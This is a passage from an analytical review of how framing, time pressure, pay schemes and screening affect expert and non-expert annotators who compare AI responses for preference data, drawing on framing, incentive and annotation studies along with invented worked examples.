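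Hsee and Jiao Zhang later extended the idea in *General Evaluability Theory*, in which knowledge can partly substitute for comparison. A music librarian doesn't need to see a second dictionary to know whether 10,000 entries is few. If the theory applies to annotation, a side-by-side display should help non-experts more than experts, because experts can already judge each answer alone. A layperson who reads only Response A may not realise that it leaves out the recovery period, but the omission is obvious next to a response that covers it.

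Comparing responses helps less with judging whether their claims are true. If one response says that 90 out of 100 patients survive and the other says that 20 out of 100 die, anyone can see that the figures conflict, but only someone who knows the field or looks it up can tell which is right. The conflict does show a non-expert what to look up. Comparison doesn't reveal the warfarin mistake, because Response A doesn't mention warfarin. Showing responses side by side should therefore narrow the gap between experts and non-experts in judging coverage. It should narrow the gap somewhat in judging claims that contradict each other, and hardly at all in judging a false claim about something the other response doesn't mention.

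Showing responses side by side may also make judgments less emotional. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* summarises earlier experiments in which people took longer over options they saw together, compared their features more and relied less on feeling. This should weaken the effect of a word like "die" on people with or without medical training.

### Frames that the display exposes and frames that it hides

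With both responses on screen, an annotator can see that 90 survivors out of 100 and 10 deaths out of 100 describe the same outcome. Aczel, Szollosi and Bago explain in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs* that researchers have long assumed people who realize what the experiment is testing will override their first answer and choose consistently. Experimenters who give each person both wordings therefore often separate them with filler questions or a delay.

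The published effect sizes don't settle whether seeing both wordings helps people resist the effect of wording. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants in total. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations in experiments that gave each person one wording (between subjects) and 0.67 in those that gave each person both (within subjects). These two figures use different units, so the larger one doesn't establish that people who saw both wordings were easier to sway.

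The between-subjects figure divides the difference between two groups' average answers by the spread of the answers. The within-subject figure divides people's average change by the spread of the changes. Those changes vary less when people who give a high rating under one wording also tend to give a high rating under the other. If ρ is the correlation between people's two answers, and answers vary equally under both wordings, the same average shift gives:

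within-subject figure = between-subjects figure / √(2(1 − ρ))

If ρ is 0.72, a shift of 0.50 between subjects is equivalent to 0.67 within subjects, so the two averages could describe effects of the same size. If ρ is 0.9, a within-subject shift of 0.67 would mean the average answer moved by only 0.30 standard deviations. McDonald and colleagues warn readers not to compare the two averages directly. Still, the within-subject average is clearly above zero (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.89), so people don't generally become consistent just because they answer both versions.

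The between-subjects figure is probably too high as well, because small experiments with weak results seem to be missing from the literature. When McDonald and colleagues added 93 hypothetical results to compensate, the estimate fell to 0.22, or from about 0.9 to 0.4 in log-odds. The correction is rough, but it is a reason to expect moderate effects even where a frame stays hidden.

The analysis provides little evidence about expertise. McDonald and colleagues compared students with non-students and found no significant difference (0.52 and 0.46), but neither group consisted of experts. About 85 percent of the between-subjects results also came from the disease problem or a close variant, so the average mostly reflects one kind of question.

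People who see both figures may still not judge neutrally. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, participants imagined being a doctor or a patient and chose between treatments. Those who read survival figures, whether alone or with mortality figures, favoured surgery more than those who read only mortality figures. If annotators react the same way, the survival figure in Response A may affect how they read both responses.

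Annotators can't detect a framing effect from the guidelines by comparing responses side by side. Suppose one project asks annotators to choose the response that would do the patient more good, and another asks them to reject the one that would do more harm. Annotators on each project judge both responses under the same instruction, so even a careful comparison can't show them that the other project's wording would have changed their choice.

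The best vignette evidence for framing effects comes from experiments that showed each person only one wording, including those in which philosophers' judgments shifted as much as other academics' did. When the framing is in the responses themselves, showing them side by side probably reduces its effect on experts and non-experts alike. If it reduces both effects by the same proportion, any gap between the two groups shrinks too.

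### Rating the same request twice

Annotators sometimes change their ratings a great deal when only the wording of a request changes. Ghafouri and colleagues studied this in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. They identified three pairs of requests that they judged to be asking for the same thing in different words. In 16.7 percent of cases, the same annotator's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points.

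| Subject of the request | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Annotators who moved more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

For the app, more than a fifth of annotators shifted by over 30 points, but their shifts almost cancelled out. Only the reactor requests produced a large shared shift, the kind that would bias a reward model.

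Some of the movement in scores is probably unrelated to wording. In PRISM, another dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same annotator gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

A reactor engineer might also deny that the reactor requests are equivalent, since one mentions rapidly increasing reactivity and the other maximising power output. Ghafouri and colleagues treated this as a difference in terminology. An engineer who thought one request more dangerous would have a good reason to rate it higher, but would score as less consistent than a layperson who couldn't tell the requests apart. A fair test of the expertise gap would need experts to check first that the paired requests are equivalent.

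Selecting annotators for consistency would change the labels too. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the least consistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Part of this may be an artifact of the rating scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Annotators' backgrounds and psychological traits explained little of the variation in consistency, but Ghafouri and colleagues didn't compare domain experts with other annotators.

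In a small survey, 15 people rated two pairs of reworded requests. The average rating moved by 17.7 points between wordings, and the shift was statistically significant for one pair (p = 0.025). Yet only two participants (about 13 percent) changed their rating by 15 points or more on either pair.

These results are hard to reconcile. The reported standard deviation of 11.5 implies that one pair shifted by about 26 points or more. Two people could produce a shift that large only if both moved across almost the whole scale while nearly everyone else moved almost 15 points in the same direction. Ghafouri and colleagues say they didn't design the survey as a controlled experiment, and it adds very little to the PluriHarms result. People rated single requests in both cases, so neither result shows how much wording affects a choice between two long responses.

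### Explaining a choice that someone else made

Wu ran an experiment in which annotators compared responses side by side. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each judged 20 pairs. After half of their choices, they saw the chosen response alone on a new page and were asked to explain why they chose it. On four of these pages, Wu secretly showed the response the participant had rejected instead. Wu also tested how reward models cope with corrupted labels.

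Participants didn't report 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants reported none. One participant chose one of two explanations of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the other for "specific and accurate information" when it appeared instead. The reasons participants gave after undetected swaps were as long as their ordinary ones and took about as much time to write.

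The 91 percent figure probably overstates how often people missed the swaps. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly objected that this was not the response they had selected, so a complaint about its quality didn't count. Some participants wrote reasons that fitted their original choice, and 40 percent showed some awareness of the swaps during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards.

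The materials also made the swaps easy to miss. Responses were 50 to 500 characters long, and participants agreed with the dataset's labels on only 56 percent of pairs, which suggests that many pairs were close. Hsee's work offers another possible reason. Someone who chose a response because it covered more than the other can no longer see that advantage once the other is gone.

Wu's participants could write sensible explanations for choices they hadn't made, after the responses had been swapped. A sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the wording of the guidelines played no part in a choice. This matters to anyone reviewing the explanations that developers such as NVIDIA collect with each preference. The result matters less for the preferences themselves, because a swap is not a framing effect and nobody swaps the responses after the choice in ordinary annotation.

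Wu didn't measure expertise. A surgeon who rejected Response B over its advice on warfarin would probably notice if B reappeared as the preferred answer, because they would remember the specific mistake. If the only difference between A and B were "90 patients live" versus "10 patients die," the surgeon would have no mistake to remember and might miss the swap as easily as anyone else.

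## Time pressure and time to reflect

A surgeon can catch the mistake about warfarin only after reading the sentence that contains it. A deadline could therefore weaken expert labels by limiting how much annotators read and check. It could also make them respond more to the wording they have already read. Experiments with very short time limits suggest that the first effect can be mistaken for the second.

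### One second to choose

Guo, Trueblood and Diederich (2016), in *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision-making*, gave 195 students in California several hundred small hypothetical choices. In a typical one, a student received $78 and chose between a sure option, worded as "Keep $20" or "Lose $58", and a gamble. Pie charts showed the gamble's odds, a 26 percent chance of keeping the whole amount and a 74 percent chance of losing it. Students had one second per choice in one block of trials and as long as they liked in the other.

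Without a time limit, participants gambled in 40 percent of the "keep" trials and 59 percent of the "lose" trials, a framing effect of 19 percentage points. With a one-second limit, they gambled in 31 and 65 percent, an effect of 34 points.

The deadline wasn't the only difference between the blocks. The screen told students to respond quickly in one and to maximise their money in the other, and they saw their earnings only in the untimed block. Guo and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments, in Germany, with matching feedback and real payments. Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021), in *Time to Pay Attention?*, later replicated the first experiment with a preregistered plan and an eye tracker. This table gives the framing effects in percentage points, with log-odds in brackets:

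| Experiment | Students | Limits compared | Effect with more time | Effect with less time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, first | 195 | None or 1 second | 19 (0.77) | 34 (1.42) |
| Guo and colleagues, second | 13 | None or 1.25 seconds | 13 (0.53) | 18 (0.75) |
| Guo and colleagues, third | 52 | 3 seconds or 1 second | 4 (0.16) | 14 (0.57) |
| Roberts and colleagues | 45 | None or 1 second | 12 (0.50) | 30 (1.24) |

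Time pressure strengthened the framing effect in all four experiments. In the replication, the effect doubled from 0.75 to 1.52 standard deviations. Very little extra time was enough to weaken it. In the third experiment, it almost disappeared under the three-second limit, when students took 1.4 seconds on average, compared with 0.7 under the one-second limit.

The first experiment also tested the wording of the instructions. For 44 of the students, the untimed screen said "Minimize your losses" instead of "Maximize your money", and this made no detectable difference. That is mildly reassuring for a developer deciding whether to ask annotators for the more helpful response or the less harmful one. But the groups were small, and students may have stopped reading a line that appeared on every trial.

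Guo and colleagues explain the effect of the deadline with two mental systems. A fast, emotional one responds to "keep" and "lose", and a slower, analytical one corrects it if there is time. Roberts and colleagues instead explain the effect by where the students looked. The sure option's pie chart had one shade for gains and another for losses, which students could apparently tell apart in their peripheral vision. In the "keep" trials, they looked at the sure option first 58 percent of the time without a deadline and 68 percent with one. In the "lose" trials, the deadline hardly changed where they looked first. The deadline likewise reduced gambling only in the "keep" trials.

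Students with a one-second limit also stopped looking sooner. They decided after a single look in 54 percent of trials, compared with 12 percent when they had no limit, and usually chose the option they had looked at. When they looked at both options under the deadline, they tended to choose the one they looked at second, probably because they had moved on only when the first was disappointing.

This explanation is plausible, but it was partly developed after the results were known. Roberts and colleagues had predicted that looking at the sure option first would strengthen the effect of its wording. Instead, under the deadline, people were more likely to choose whichever option they looked at first. The study also didn't control where people looked, so some first looks may reflect a preference that was already forming. Still, people can't weigh an option they haven't seen. An annotator short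 of time might similarly read one response properly, find it acceptable and only skim the other.

### Whether thinking longer strengthens a frame

Igou and Bless (2007), in *On undesirable consequences of thinking*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In three studies, framing effects were largest when people could think hard about the problem. The first study used decision time as a sign of how much people had thought. The second motivated some people to think by making them accountable for their decisions, and the third varied how much time people had. Guo and colleagues also discuss a 1993 study by Svenson and Benson, in which a 40-second limit reduced framing effects on lotteries and the disease problem.

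Igou and Bless argue that careful readers do more constructive thinking, meaning they work out for themselves what an ambiguous problem leaves open, and that a frame can influence what they conclude. In their first study, effort no longer increased the framing effect when the context left less to work out. DeKay's finding that complete descriptions more than halve the usual framing effect also fits this account, although DeKay didn't vary how hard people thought.

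Roberts and colleagues suggest that the two sets of results differ because of the materials. Time pressure has tended to increase framing effects in tasks with pictures and to reduce them in tasks with a lot of text. People see the shade of a pie chart at once, but they have to read a sentence before it can influence them. Annotation mostly involves text, so the results under the 40-second limit are probably a better guide to it than those under the one-second limit.

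For annotation, then, the effect of time pressure depends on where the frame appears. A hurried annotator may never reach a survival rate in the sixth paragraph of a response, in which case it can't sway them. But annotators normally read the guidelines before they start the task, so a deadline doesn't protect them from a loaded phrase there. If the deadline also keeps them from finding good reasons to prefer one response, the phrase may influence them more.

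### A compulsory pause

Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave people more time instead of less. They assigned half of their respondents at random to a reflection condition, with instructions to consider arguments on both sides and how they might respond to "different ways of describing the case". After reading each case, these respondents had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer, with the text still on the screen, and could then take as long as they liked. The table shows median response times in seconds:

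| Case | No special instructions | Reflection condition |
|---|---|---|
| First trolley problem | 49 | 98 |
| Second trolley problem | 34 | 66 |
| First risky choice | 45 | 77 |
| Second risky choice | 33 | 59 |

People spent some of the extra time reading the added instructions, so their time for thought increased by less than the total. But they evidently used it, because their verdicts changed. They judged both pushing and dropping someone more harshly than the other respondents did, and 39 percent of them gave the two trolley cases the same rating, compared with 54 percent of the others. The wording of the risky choices and the order of the cases still affected them about as much as everyone else, whether they were philosophers or other academics.

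The study had about 690 respondents in each condition for the first risky choice, enough to detect a 50% reduction in the framing effect almost every time but a 25% reduction only about half the time. The evidence on whether reflection helps experts more than non-experts is much weaker. Judging from the group sizes, the standard error for the change in the expertise gap is about 0.5 in log-odds, twice that for the gap itself. Reflection could have helped philosophers considerably more or considerably less than other academics without the study detecting it.

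The result also fits poorly with Igou and Bless's account, which suggests that more thought should have strengthened the effect of the words "saved" and "die". Perhaps respondents without the pause had already thought as much as they were going to about what the numbers meant.

Removing time can increase framing effects while adding it does nothing, for a similar reason. A student with one second often chose before looking at both options, so a little more time supplied missing information. But someone who has spent 45 seconds on fewer than a hundred words has normally read all of them, so another half-minute reveals no new facts. To avoid the framing effect, the reader would have to restate "200 saved" as "600 die" in the 800-person version of the problem and then treat both descriptions equally. The instructions suggested doing something like this but didn't include the other wording.

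This suggests that extra time helps annotators when they haven't yet read or checked something relevant. A pause is unlikely to help an annotator who has read both responses, found no mistakes and still has to decide which is more helpful.

### How long annotators take

Published times for comparing AI responses vary widely. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had 51 practising lawyers judge AI-written legal work, and the median comparison took 1.92 minutes. The two answers in a typical pair differed by about 600 words, and the longest of the three answers to each task was usually about twice the length of the shortest. These figures suggest that a pair contained roughly 3,000 words, so the median comparison took about 0.6 minutes per thousand words.

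That exaggerates the lawyers' speed, because each answer appeared in two of the three comparisons for a task and they didn't have to read it from scratch the second time. Counting each answer once gives about 1.3 minutes per thousand words. Adults typically need about four minutes to read that much, so the lawyers must still have skimmed a lot.

For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), Hwang, Naik and colleagues hired experts to rank AI-written research reports in sets of three. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes on average, or 90 minutes when the experts also judged relevance, coverage and citations separately. The table is based on an assumed length of 2,000 to 4,000 words per report.

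Commercial raters may have a fixed time limit. casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces a Guardian report about a contractor who rated responses from Google's Gemini models. The time limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, and the work included fact-checking responses of about 500 words or more. The table assumes two responses per task. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, citing Bloomberg, reports that raters of Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, sometimes had only three minutes.

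| Task | Time | Approximate words | Minutes per thousand words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers comparing two answers | 1.9 minutes (median) | 3,000 | 0.6, or 1.3 counting each answer once |
| Experts ranking three reports | 45 to 50 minutes (average) | 6,000 to 12,000 | 4 to 8 |
| Google rater, earlier timer | 30 minutes (limit) | 1,000 | 30 |
| Google rater, later timer | 15 minutes (limit) | 1,000 | 15 |
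| First risky choice, no reflection condition | 45 seconds (median) | 100 | 7.5 |

The last row, from Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, is for comparison. Their respondents spent several times as long on each word as the lawyers did, so we can't assume that annotators judge more carefully just because their tasks take longer.

The Google figures are maximum times, and one rater's account may not be typical. But they illustrate why a shorter deadline can reduce checking time by a larger proportion than total time. If reading both responses takes four minutes, the earlier 30-minute limit left 26 minutes to check whether claims are true, and the later 15-minute limit leaves 11. Halving the limit therefore cuts checking time by about 58%.

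Yang and colleagues encouraged the lawyers to spend no more than 20 minutes on each judgment. The lawyers typically used about a tenth of that, so a longer limit would probably have changed very little. Giving them a written list of criteria slowed them down. Scoring a single answer against the list took a median of 4.73 minutes, or about three minutes per thousand words.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the quick comparisons may partly reflect shortcuts, such as favouring the longer answer. Length was associated with the lawyers' choices. When the researchers replaced the weaker answer with one longer than the stronger answer, support for the stronger answer fell from 70 to 44 percent. Whether haste was responsible is less clear. In the original comparisons, the answer meant to be better was nearly always the longer one. Lawyers chose it about 65 percent of the time in the faster half of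 the evaluations and 71 percent in the slower half. If haste had made them rely on length, the figure should have been higher in the faster half. This evidence is weak because lawyers chose their own pace, and the slower evaluations may have involved different kinds of task.

### How a deadline could change the expertise gap

A deadline could narrow or widen the gap between experts and non-experts, depending on who loses more of the information they need. Return to the warfarin example, in which a phrase in the guidelines lowers the log-odds of choosing the correct response by 0.5 among people who miss the mistake. The table varies how many people notice it, and all the figures are invented:

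| Situation | Surgeons who notice | Laypeople who notice | Surgeons' framing effect | Laypeople's framing effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Deadline stops surgeons checking | 40% | 15% | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Surgeons still find the mistake quickly | 75% | 5% | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Deadline stops surgeons checking, and the phrase has a stronger effect (0.8) | 40% | 15% | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

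In the second row, the gap shrinks because the surgeons lose most of what set them apart from laypeople. In the third, the surgeons know that advice about blood thinners before an operation is worth checking, so they go straight to it, while laypeople no longer have time to look anything up. The gap widens even though the surgeons do no better than before.

The last row adds the possibility that pressure makes the phrase itself more influential. The gap is the same as with no deadline, but the surgeons' framing effect has doubled. A developer who compared only the gaps with and without the deadline would conclude that the deadline did no harm.

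Which row is closest to real annotation probably depends on the kind of mistake. A surgeon can recognise bad advice about warfarin when reading it, whereas most laypeople would need a search engine. A limit that leaves time to read but little time to search, like the later Google timer, should therefore widen the gap between them on such mistakes. But even a surgeon usually has to look up an invented reference, so cutting search time would remove the surgeon's advantage there. At the lawyers' pace, nobody reads everything, and experts keep an advantage only if they know where to look.

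There is some reason to think the expertise findings carry over, since Helm and colleagues' cardiologists made better diagnoses from less information. But lawyers with up to seven years of experience chose the answer meant to be better about 74 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for those with at least 20 years. Senior lawyers may simply prefer shorter answers, and the most experienced group had only seven people. All the annotators were lawyers, so this comparison can't show how they would differ from laypeople, but it gives no sign that longer practice helped them find the intended difference quickly.

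Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested framing, expertise and time together, but they added time for reflection and imposed no deadline. Guo and colleagues and Roberts and colleagues imposed deadlines but tested only students. None of these studies shows how a deadline changes the gap between experts and laypeople. To measure that in annotation, a developer could randomly assign both doctors and laypeople to a short or a long timer and to one of two equivalent wordings of the guidelines. The response pairs should include some with a mistake that a doctor would recognise, some with a mistake that anyone would have to look up, and some with no mistake.

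## Pay and incentives

A generous time limit helps only annotators who have a reason to use it, and the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* typically used about a tenth of theirs. Pay could give annotators a reason by rewarding careful work. It can also change which answer benefits them, and it affects who takes the job. These effects can conflict. For example, a bonus might make a surgeon read more closely but also make them less willing to disagree with colleagues.

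### Paying for effort

Economists have long suspected that people would show fewer biases if mistakes cost them real money. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where they could afford very large bonuses. Each student first answered two questions of one type with no bonus, then two of another type with a bonus for a correct answer, either $1.30 or $130 depending on the session. The students' median monthly income was about $120.

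The table shows how accuracy and response times differed between the two bonuses:

| Task | Correct with $1.30 bonus | Change with $130 bonus | Extra time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 38% | +10 points | 35% |
| Estimating a probability from percentages | 11% | −3 points | 47% |
| Estimating a probability from counts and a diagram | 25% | +8 points | 52% |
| Testing a rule about numbered and coloured cards | 19% | −5 points | 30% |
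| Testing a rule about the drinking age | 59% | +3 points | 28% |

Only the improvement on the puzzles was statistically significant. In another task, students estimated quantities after seeing an arbitrary number, and the larger bonus did not reduce that number's influence on their estimates. Across all the tasks, students with the larger bonus took 39 percent longer.

Enke and colleagues suggest that effort helps people reject a wrong answer that is easy to disprove, but it doesn't give them a method they lack. Anyone who stops to check can see that a ball costing 10 cents doesn't fit the bat-and-ball puzzle. Checking helps less when someone doesn't know how to combine a medical test's accuracy with the rarity of the disease.

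The $1.30 bonus made no detectable difference to response times compared with no bonus. That comparison is weaker because everyone answered the unpaid questions first, but it suggests that a small bonus per label may get a developer very little extra care from annotators.

These results don't settle whether pay reduces framing effects, because Enke and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with an objectively correct answer, which the disease problem lacks.

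### Framing problems with real money

To test framing with real losses, researchers usually give participants money and then let them lose part of it. Anton Kühberger and colleagues did this in 2002, comparing real with hypothetical payoffs and small with medium ones. Kühberger's *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* reports that people showed the usual pattern, being cautious about gains and gambling on losses, only with medium payoffs. With small payoffs they tended to gamble, apparently because so little was at stake.

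Vieider (2008), in *Separating Real Incentives and Accountability*, pointed out that experiments with real payments often differ from hypothetical ones in more than the money, because participants who collect winnings from an experimenter may feel that someone is watching their choices. Vieider varied payment and accountability separately among 166 volunteers in Rotterdam. Some played for real money, with one in five chosen at random to have a choice paid out. Some expected to explain their choices in an interview, while the others answered anonymously.

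Everyone saw two versions of the same problem on one page. In the gain version, participants received €20 and chose between another €5 for certain and a 25 percent chance of another €20. In the loss version, they received €40 and chose between giving up €15 for certain and a 75 percent chance of losing €20. Both versions offer €25 for certain or a gamble that leaves the participant with €40 a quarter of the time and €20 otherwise. The last column is the share who gambled on the loss version minus the share who gambled on the gain version, calculated from Vieider's counts:

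| Condition | Gambled only on the loss version | Gambled only on the gain version | Total who switched | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical, anonymous | 18 of 43 | 6 of 43 | 56% | 28 points |
| Real money, anonymous | 15 of 42 | 7 of 42 | 52% | 19 points |
| Hypothetical, interview | 14 of 43 | 3 of 43 | 40% | 26 points |
| Real money, interview | 6 of 38 | 8 of 38 | 37% | −5 points |

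Vieider concluded that expecting an interview made people more consistent (p = 0.041) and that real money did not (p = 0.73). That is right for the number of people who switched, but the net shift matters more for a reward model because switches in opposite directions cancel out. Real money cut the net shift from 27 to 8 points when the interview and anonymous groups are combined, while the interview cut it from 24 to 11. Chance could explain either reduction (p is about 0.06 for money and 0.22 for the interview). But Vieider found strong evidence that real money made people gamble less on losses, so the claim that pay has no effect on framing would be too strong.

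More money doesn't reliably make people more consistent, either. In another of Vieider's tasks, anonymous participants chose the worse of two bets on average 3.4 times out of 6 when the prizes were hypothetical and 4.1 times when they were real. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024) found that raising the stakes increased violations of standard choice theory in the Allais paradox, where accountants did little better than students.

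The interview result is relevant because annotators often have to justify their choices in writing. But Vieider's participants could see both versions and had an obvious inconsistency to avoid, whereas annotators have only one set of guidelines. Vieider also notes that accountability generally makes people think harder when they don't know what their audience wants to hear. Annotators have a fairly good idea of what their reviewers want, because the reviewers use the same guidelines.

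None of this shows that a bonus would help experts resist a frame more than it would help non-experts, so when responses are evenly matched, a bonus would probably not change the expertise gap much. Long responses are different because an annotator may not have read or checked everything in them. Nairobi students could read a whole question in a minute or two, whereas the lawyers must have skimmed a lot, so extra effort can make more difference in annotation.

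That effort would probably shrink the gap, because non-experts have more mistakes left to find. If a bonus raised the share of laypeople who notice the warfarin mistake from 20 to 40 percent, the gap in that example would fall from 0.15 to 0.08. If it instead raised the surgeons' share from 80 to 95 percent, the gap would grow only to 0.17. These figures are invented. The opposite could happen with a mistake that a layperson wouldn't think to look up.

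### Paying for agreement

A developer has to identify careful labels before rewarding them. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes two obstacles. There is often no true label, because annotators can legitimately prefer different responses. It is also hard to judge one annotator's effort from the finished AI system's performance, which is known only later and depends on many people's work. Developers may be tempted to pay or retain annotators whose labels match those of their colleagues or a reviewer.

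Paying annotators to agree with their colleagues can make it costly for an expert to resist a frame. Suppose annotators earn $1 each time their label matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. Under neutral guidelines, 45 percent of colleagues choose response A and 55 percent choose B, so an expert who thinks B is better earns 55 cents on average by choosing it. Then a phrase in the guidelines raises the share choosing A to 60 percent. The expert recognises that the phrase has nothing to do with quality and still thinks B is better, but choosing B now earns 40 cents on average, while choosing A earns 60. Over a hundred such pairs, an expert who labels honestly earns $20 less on average than one who follows the frame.

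*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives a simpler example. Most people guess that Florida is the US state closest to Africa. The answer is Maine, but someone who knows this may still say Florida if they are paid for agreeing with others. Kong and Schoenebeck assume that experts know what less expert people believe. If so, experts are better able than others to tell when an honest answer will cost them money.

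An expert whose own judgment is unaffected by the wording can therefore produce labels that depend heavily on it. Suppose experts who answer honestly choose A 30 percent of the time under either set of guidelines. Other experts try to earn the bonus by choosing whichever response most colleagues prefer, which is B under the neutral guidelines and A under the loaded ones. Non-experts report what they think, and the share choosing A rises from 45 percent under the neutral guidelines to 60 percent under the loaded ones, a framing effect of 0.61 in log-odds.

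| Experts who follow the bonus | Experts choosing A, neutral | Experts choosing A, loaded | Experts' framing effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 27% | 37% | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| 25% | 22.5% | 47.5% | 1.14 | −0.53 |
| 50% | 15% | 65% | 2.35 | −1.75 |

The experts' advantage disappears if about one expert in eight chooses labels to earn the bonus. If more do, the phrase affects experts' labels more than non-experts' labels, even though the experts' private opinions haven't changed.

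The result changes if more than a sixth of the colleagues are experts who see through the phrase and always choose B. B then becomes the majority choice again, and honesty pays better. To make use of this, a developer could compare experts only with other experts. But each expert would still have to trust the others to answer honestly, because an expert who expected them to go along with the phrase would earn more by doing the same.

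These proportions don't come from real annotators, and people don't always exploit such schemes. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, describe mixed results from experiments that paid people by comparing their reports. Participants answered truthfully in some experiments, but in another they settled on matching, uninformative answers. Some experts would give up 20 cents to say what they think. They might be less willing to give up the job, so a rule that drops annotators for low agreement could have a stronger effect than a bonus.

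Paying people for agreement also discourages careful reading. Gao and colleagues note that students grading each other's essays can see length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance, and can agree on grades from those alone. They proved that a scheme that pays people only by comparing their reports, with no advance information about the pattern honest reports should have, can't guarantee that honest effort is always the most rewarding arrangement for everyone.

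Kong and Schoenebeck's invented figures for essay grading show why. If two graders judge an essay's quality, each is right 70 percent of the time, so they agree 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If they judge the writing style instead, each is right 90 percent of the time, and they agree 82 percent of the time. If they report whether the essay is long, they always agree. A grader who judges quality while everyone else reports length would match the others only half the time, because length and quality are unrelated in this example.

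A surgeon is no better than a layperson at judging a response's length. If paying annotators for agreement leads both to rely on length, the gap between them shrinks because the surgeon has stopped using medical knowledge. Kong and Schoenebeck propose asking people for their own answer and a prediction of what less informed colleagues would say, and paying more for the harder information. A surgeon could then report that most people would choose B for its warmer tone, but that A is better because B gives dangerous advice about warfarin.

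### Paying for known answers

Developers can avoid rewarding conformity by mixing in items for which they already have a trusted answer. Gao and colleagues recommend comparing some reports with a trusted evaluator's and paying a flat amount for the rest. They proved that this method gives stronger incentives for honesty, with fewer trusted answers, than a scheme that also rewards agreement with peers. The proof relies on a condition that all the peer-comparison schemes they examined meet.

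Suppose the developer checks one label in ten from the expert who prefers B and pays $10 for a match with the trusted answer. If the expert is 90 percent sure that the trusted evaluator would choose B, then choosing B earns 90 cents on average and choosing A earns 10 cents, regardless of what colleagues choose. This works only if the trusted evaluator does not share the frame. If the evaluator works from the same loaded guidelines and has a 60 percent chance of choosing A, the expert again earns an average of 60 cents for A and 40 cents for B.

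*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) gives two criteria for choosing which items to check. Their answers should be highly certain, and they should look like ordinary items, so that annotators can't save their effort for the tests. In experiments with preference data, such items revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual survey attention checks, which instruct respondents to pick a particular answer.

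In ordinary statistical testing, the error rate can fall exponentially as the number of checks, n, grows. In the *Golden Questions* model, where annotators choose their effort with the test in mind, it falls only as 1/√(n log n). Going from 100 checks to 400 therefore reduces the error rate by a factor of about 2.3, so a developer can't remove the remaining problem by adding a few more checks.

Items with known answers are also of limited use against framing, because their answers must be highly certain and a frame usually changes few labels on such pairs. Paying for known answers rewards a surgeon for spotting the warfarin mistake, so it should preserve or widen the gap on pairs with errors that experts can recognise. It doesn't directly reward ignoring a loaded phrase when two responses are equally good. Its main benefit on those pairs is that, unlike agreement pay, it doesn't penalise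 experts for dissenting.

### Who takes the work

Pay for people with advanced degrees varies widely. Hwang and colleagues recruited four people with PhDs and one with a master's degree through the freelancing site Upwork, at an average of $31 an hour. At that rate, ranking one set of three research reports cost about $23 to $26. Advisor Perspectives reported in 2026 that some gig workers who train AI make $1,000 an hour.

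A practising surgeon would probably turn down $31 an hour, while a junior researcher might accept it. A low rate may fill the expert group with people early in their careers or with time to spare. That isn't necessarily a loss, since longer experience brought no clear benefit to the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* and greater expertise didn't make philosophers reliably harder to sway. A higher rate can attract people who know more, but there is little reason to expect them to be much less swayed by wording.

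Screening has a clearer effect on the gap. Degrees and work experience, which NVIDIA's team required for some prompts, are easy to check, but competence often isn't. *Truthful Information Elicitation from Hybrid Crowds* (2021) notes that competence is hard to estimate when nobody has the correct answers. When correct answers are available, a developer can use a test to select both experts and capable people without degrees.

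Suppose a medical test passes 90 percent of the people who would notice the warfarin mistake and 30 percent of those who wouldn't. Selecting only those who pass raises the share who would notice it from 20 to 43 percent among lay applicants and from 80 to 92 percent among surgeons. The gap falls from 0.15 to about 0.09, mostly because the remaining laypeople are no longer typical. This example is also invented, but the students in the accountants' study were similarly atypical, since they were unusually good at reasoning puzzles.

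A developer who screens everyone well may therefore find little difference between experts and non-experts, even if the experts are good. A bad test could produce the same result. If the answer key includes close pairs that reviewers judged under a loaded phrase, applicants who respond to the phrase are more likely to pass, whether or not they have a degree. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that checks based on agreement have the same weakness. A developer can reduce the risk by testing applicants only on pairs with a demonstrable mistake, though such a test won't identify people who resist framing when there is no mistake to find.

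## Rubrics, training and the wording of the question

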